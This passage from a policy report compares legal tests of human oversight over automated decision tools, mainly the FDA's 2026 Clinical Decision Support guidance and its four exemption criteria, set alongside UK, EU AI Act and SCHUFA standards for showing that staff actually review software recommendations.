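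These rules apply whether or not the tool processes personal data or counts as AI. But they bind public bodies, not private employers or banks, and Parliament can override them. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions for which an official is responsible. To enforce the rules, a claimant must go to court, usually within three months, with evidence of how an office works, such as the documents Privacy International obtained about IPIC.

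### The FDA and advice a clinician can review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that still meets the definition may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, nonbinding interpretation of the law. The agency issued it on 6 January to replace a 2022 version and corrected it on 29 January. Under the statute, which is binding, software must meet all four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a device.

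1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

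Under the criterion about images, no program that reads mammograms qualifies for the exemption, even if the radiologist is free to disagree with it. Recommendations to patients don't qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the revision does not address tools for patients and consumers.

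To pass the FDA's test for independent review, software must explain its recommendations; accuracy alone isn't enough. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and on whose data. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. One of the FDA's examples, which suggests treatments for kidney failure, passes because the doctor can see which guideline it applies, how the patient matches the criteria, and whether anything was missing from the record. Another, which uses the radiologist's written report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases but fails because the doctor can't tell which information it used or what mattered most in the recommendation.

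A program can also lose the exemption if its advice is urgent. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias is stronger under pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, as is a sepsis alarm.

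### What changed from 2022

The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still treats a specific output or directive as failing the third criterion, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison of the two versions, also lists the added examples among the main changes.

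On the ten-level scale of automation, the FDA previously drew its line between a short list of options (level 3) and a single suggestion (level 4). It has now moved that line for some tools. The change is reasonable, since adding bad alternatives to a list helps nobody. But seeing a list reminds doctors that they have a choice, and the developer now has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate.

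The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to these decisions stays the same and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the agency will now consider the level of automation as well as time pressure when it judges whether a clinician can review the advice.

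The fourth criterion is weak because it covers only what a clinician could do. The FDA assumes that the clinicians in its non-urgent examples have enough time and training to review the guidelines or studies. In the Chinese trial, specialists spent about 15 seconds on the chatbot's report. A tool can meet the criterion with a complete explanation that nobody opens, and even when people do read explanations, these have a poor record of helping them reject bad advice.

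### What an authority would have to show

The table applies each test to the earlier example of a caseworker who has to clear 60 recommendations in a day, reads 32 files and approves the other 28 unread. For the FDA's test, it assumes the caseworker is a clinician.

| Test | Best evidence that staff decide | Do the 28 unread approvals count against the organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Many people with bad scores got good outcomes | Only if bad scores almost always lead to bad outcomes |
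| AI Act, Article 14 | Clear instructions, trained staff and a working override | Not directly, if the system was properly designed |
| UK data protection law | A record that someone with authority considered each case before the decision took effect | Probably, all 28 |
| Rules on fettering and delegation | Written reasons, and past cases in which staff departed from the advice | Yes, if staff never consider exceptions |
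| FDA's fourth criterion | Labels and screens that show the basis for the advice | No |

An agency can prepare the evidence for Article 14 and the FDA before anyone uses the tool. This makes the tests easy to apply and predictable for developers, who need to know the rules before they build anything. But an organisation can also pass them even if its staff never read the files. Ben Green objects that human oversight policies justify flawed tools by relying on a check nobody has shown to work, and his objection applies most directly to these tests.

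The British test looks most closely at what happened in the individual case. To meet it, the office would need logs showing that an official opened the file before approving the recommendation, and the official would need enough time in the working day to have read it. The federal judge in the Kentucky facial recognition case asked for something similar when he objected to an arrest made without corroborating the software's match. But if officials have to record their involvement, they may routinely tick a box without reviewing the file.

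Outcome data like those in SCHUFA are harder to fake, but they count against people who agree with the advice as well as people who defer to it. An agency could tell the two apart using researchers' methods, such as hiding the advice in some cases or planting wrong advice. None of these laws clearly requires testing a tool's users this way. The FDA comes closest, saying that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" to show that clinicians can review the advice.
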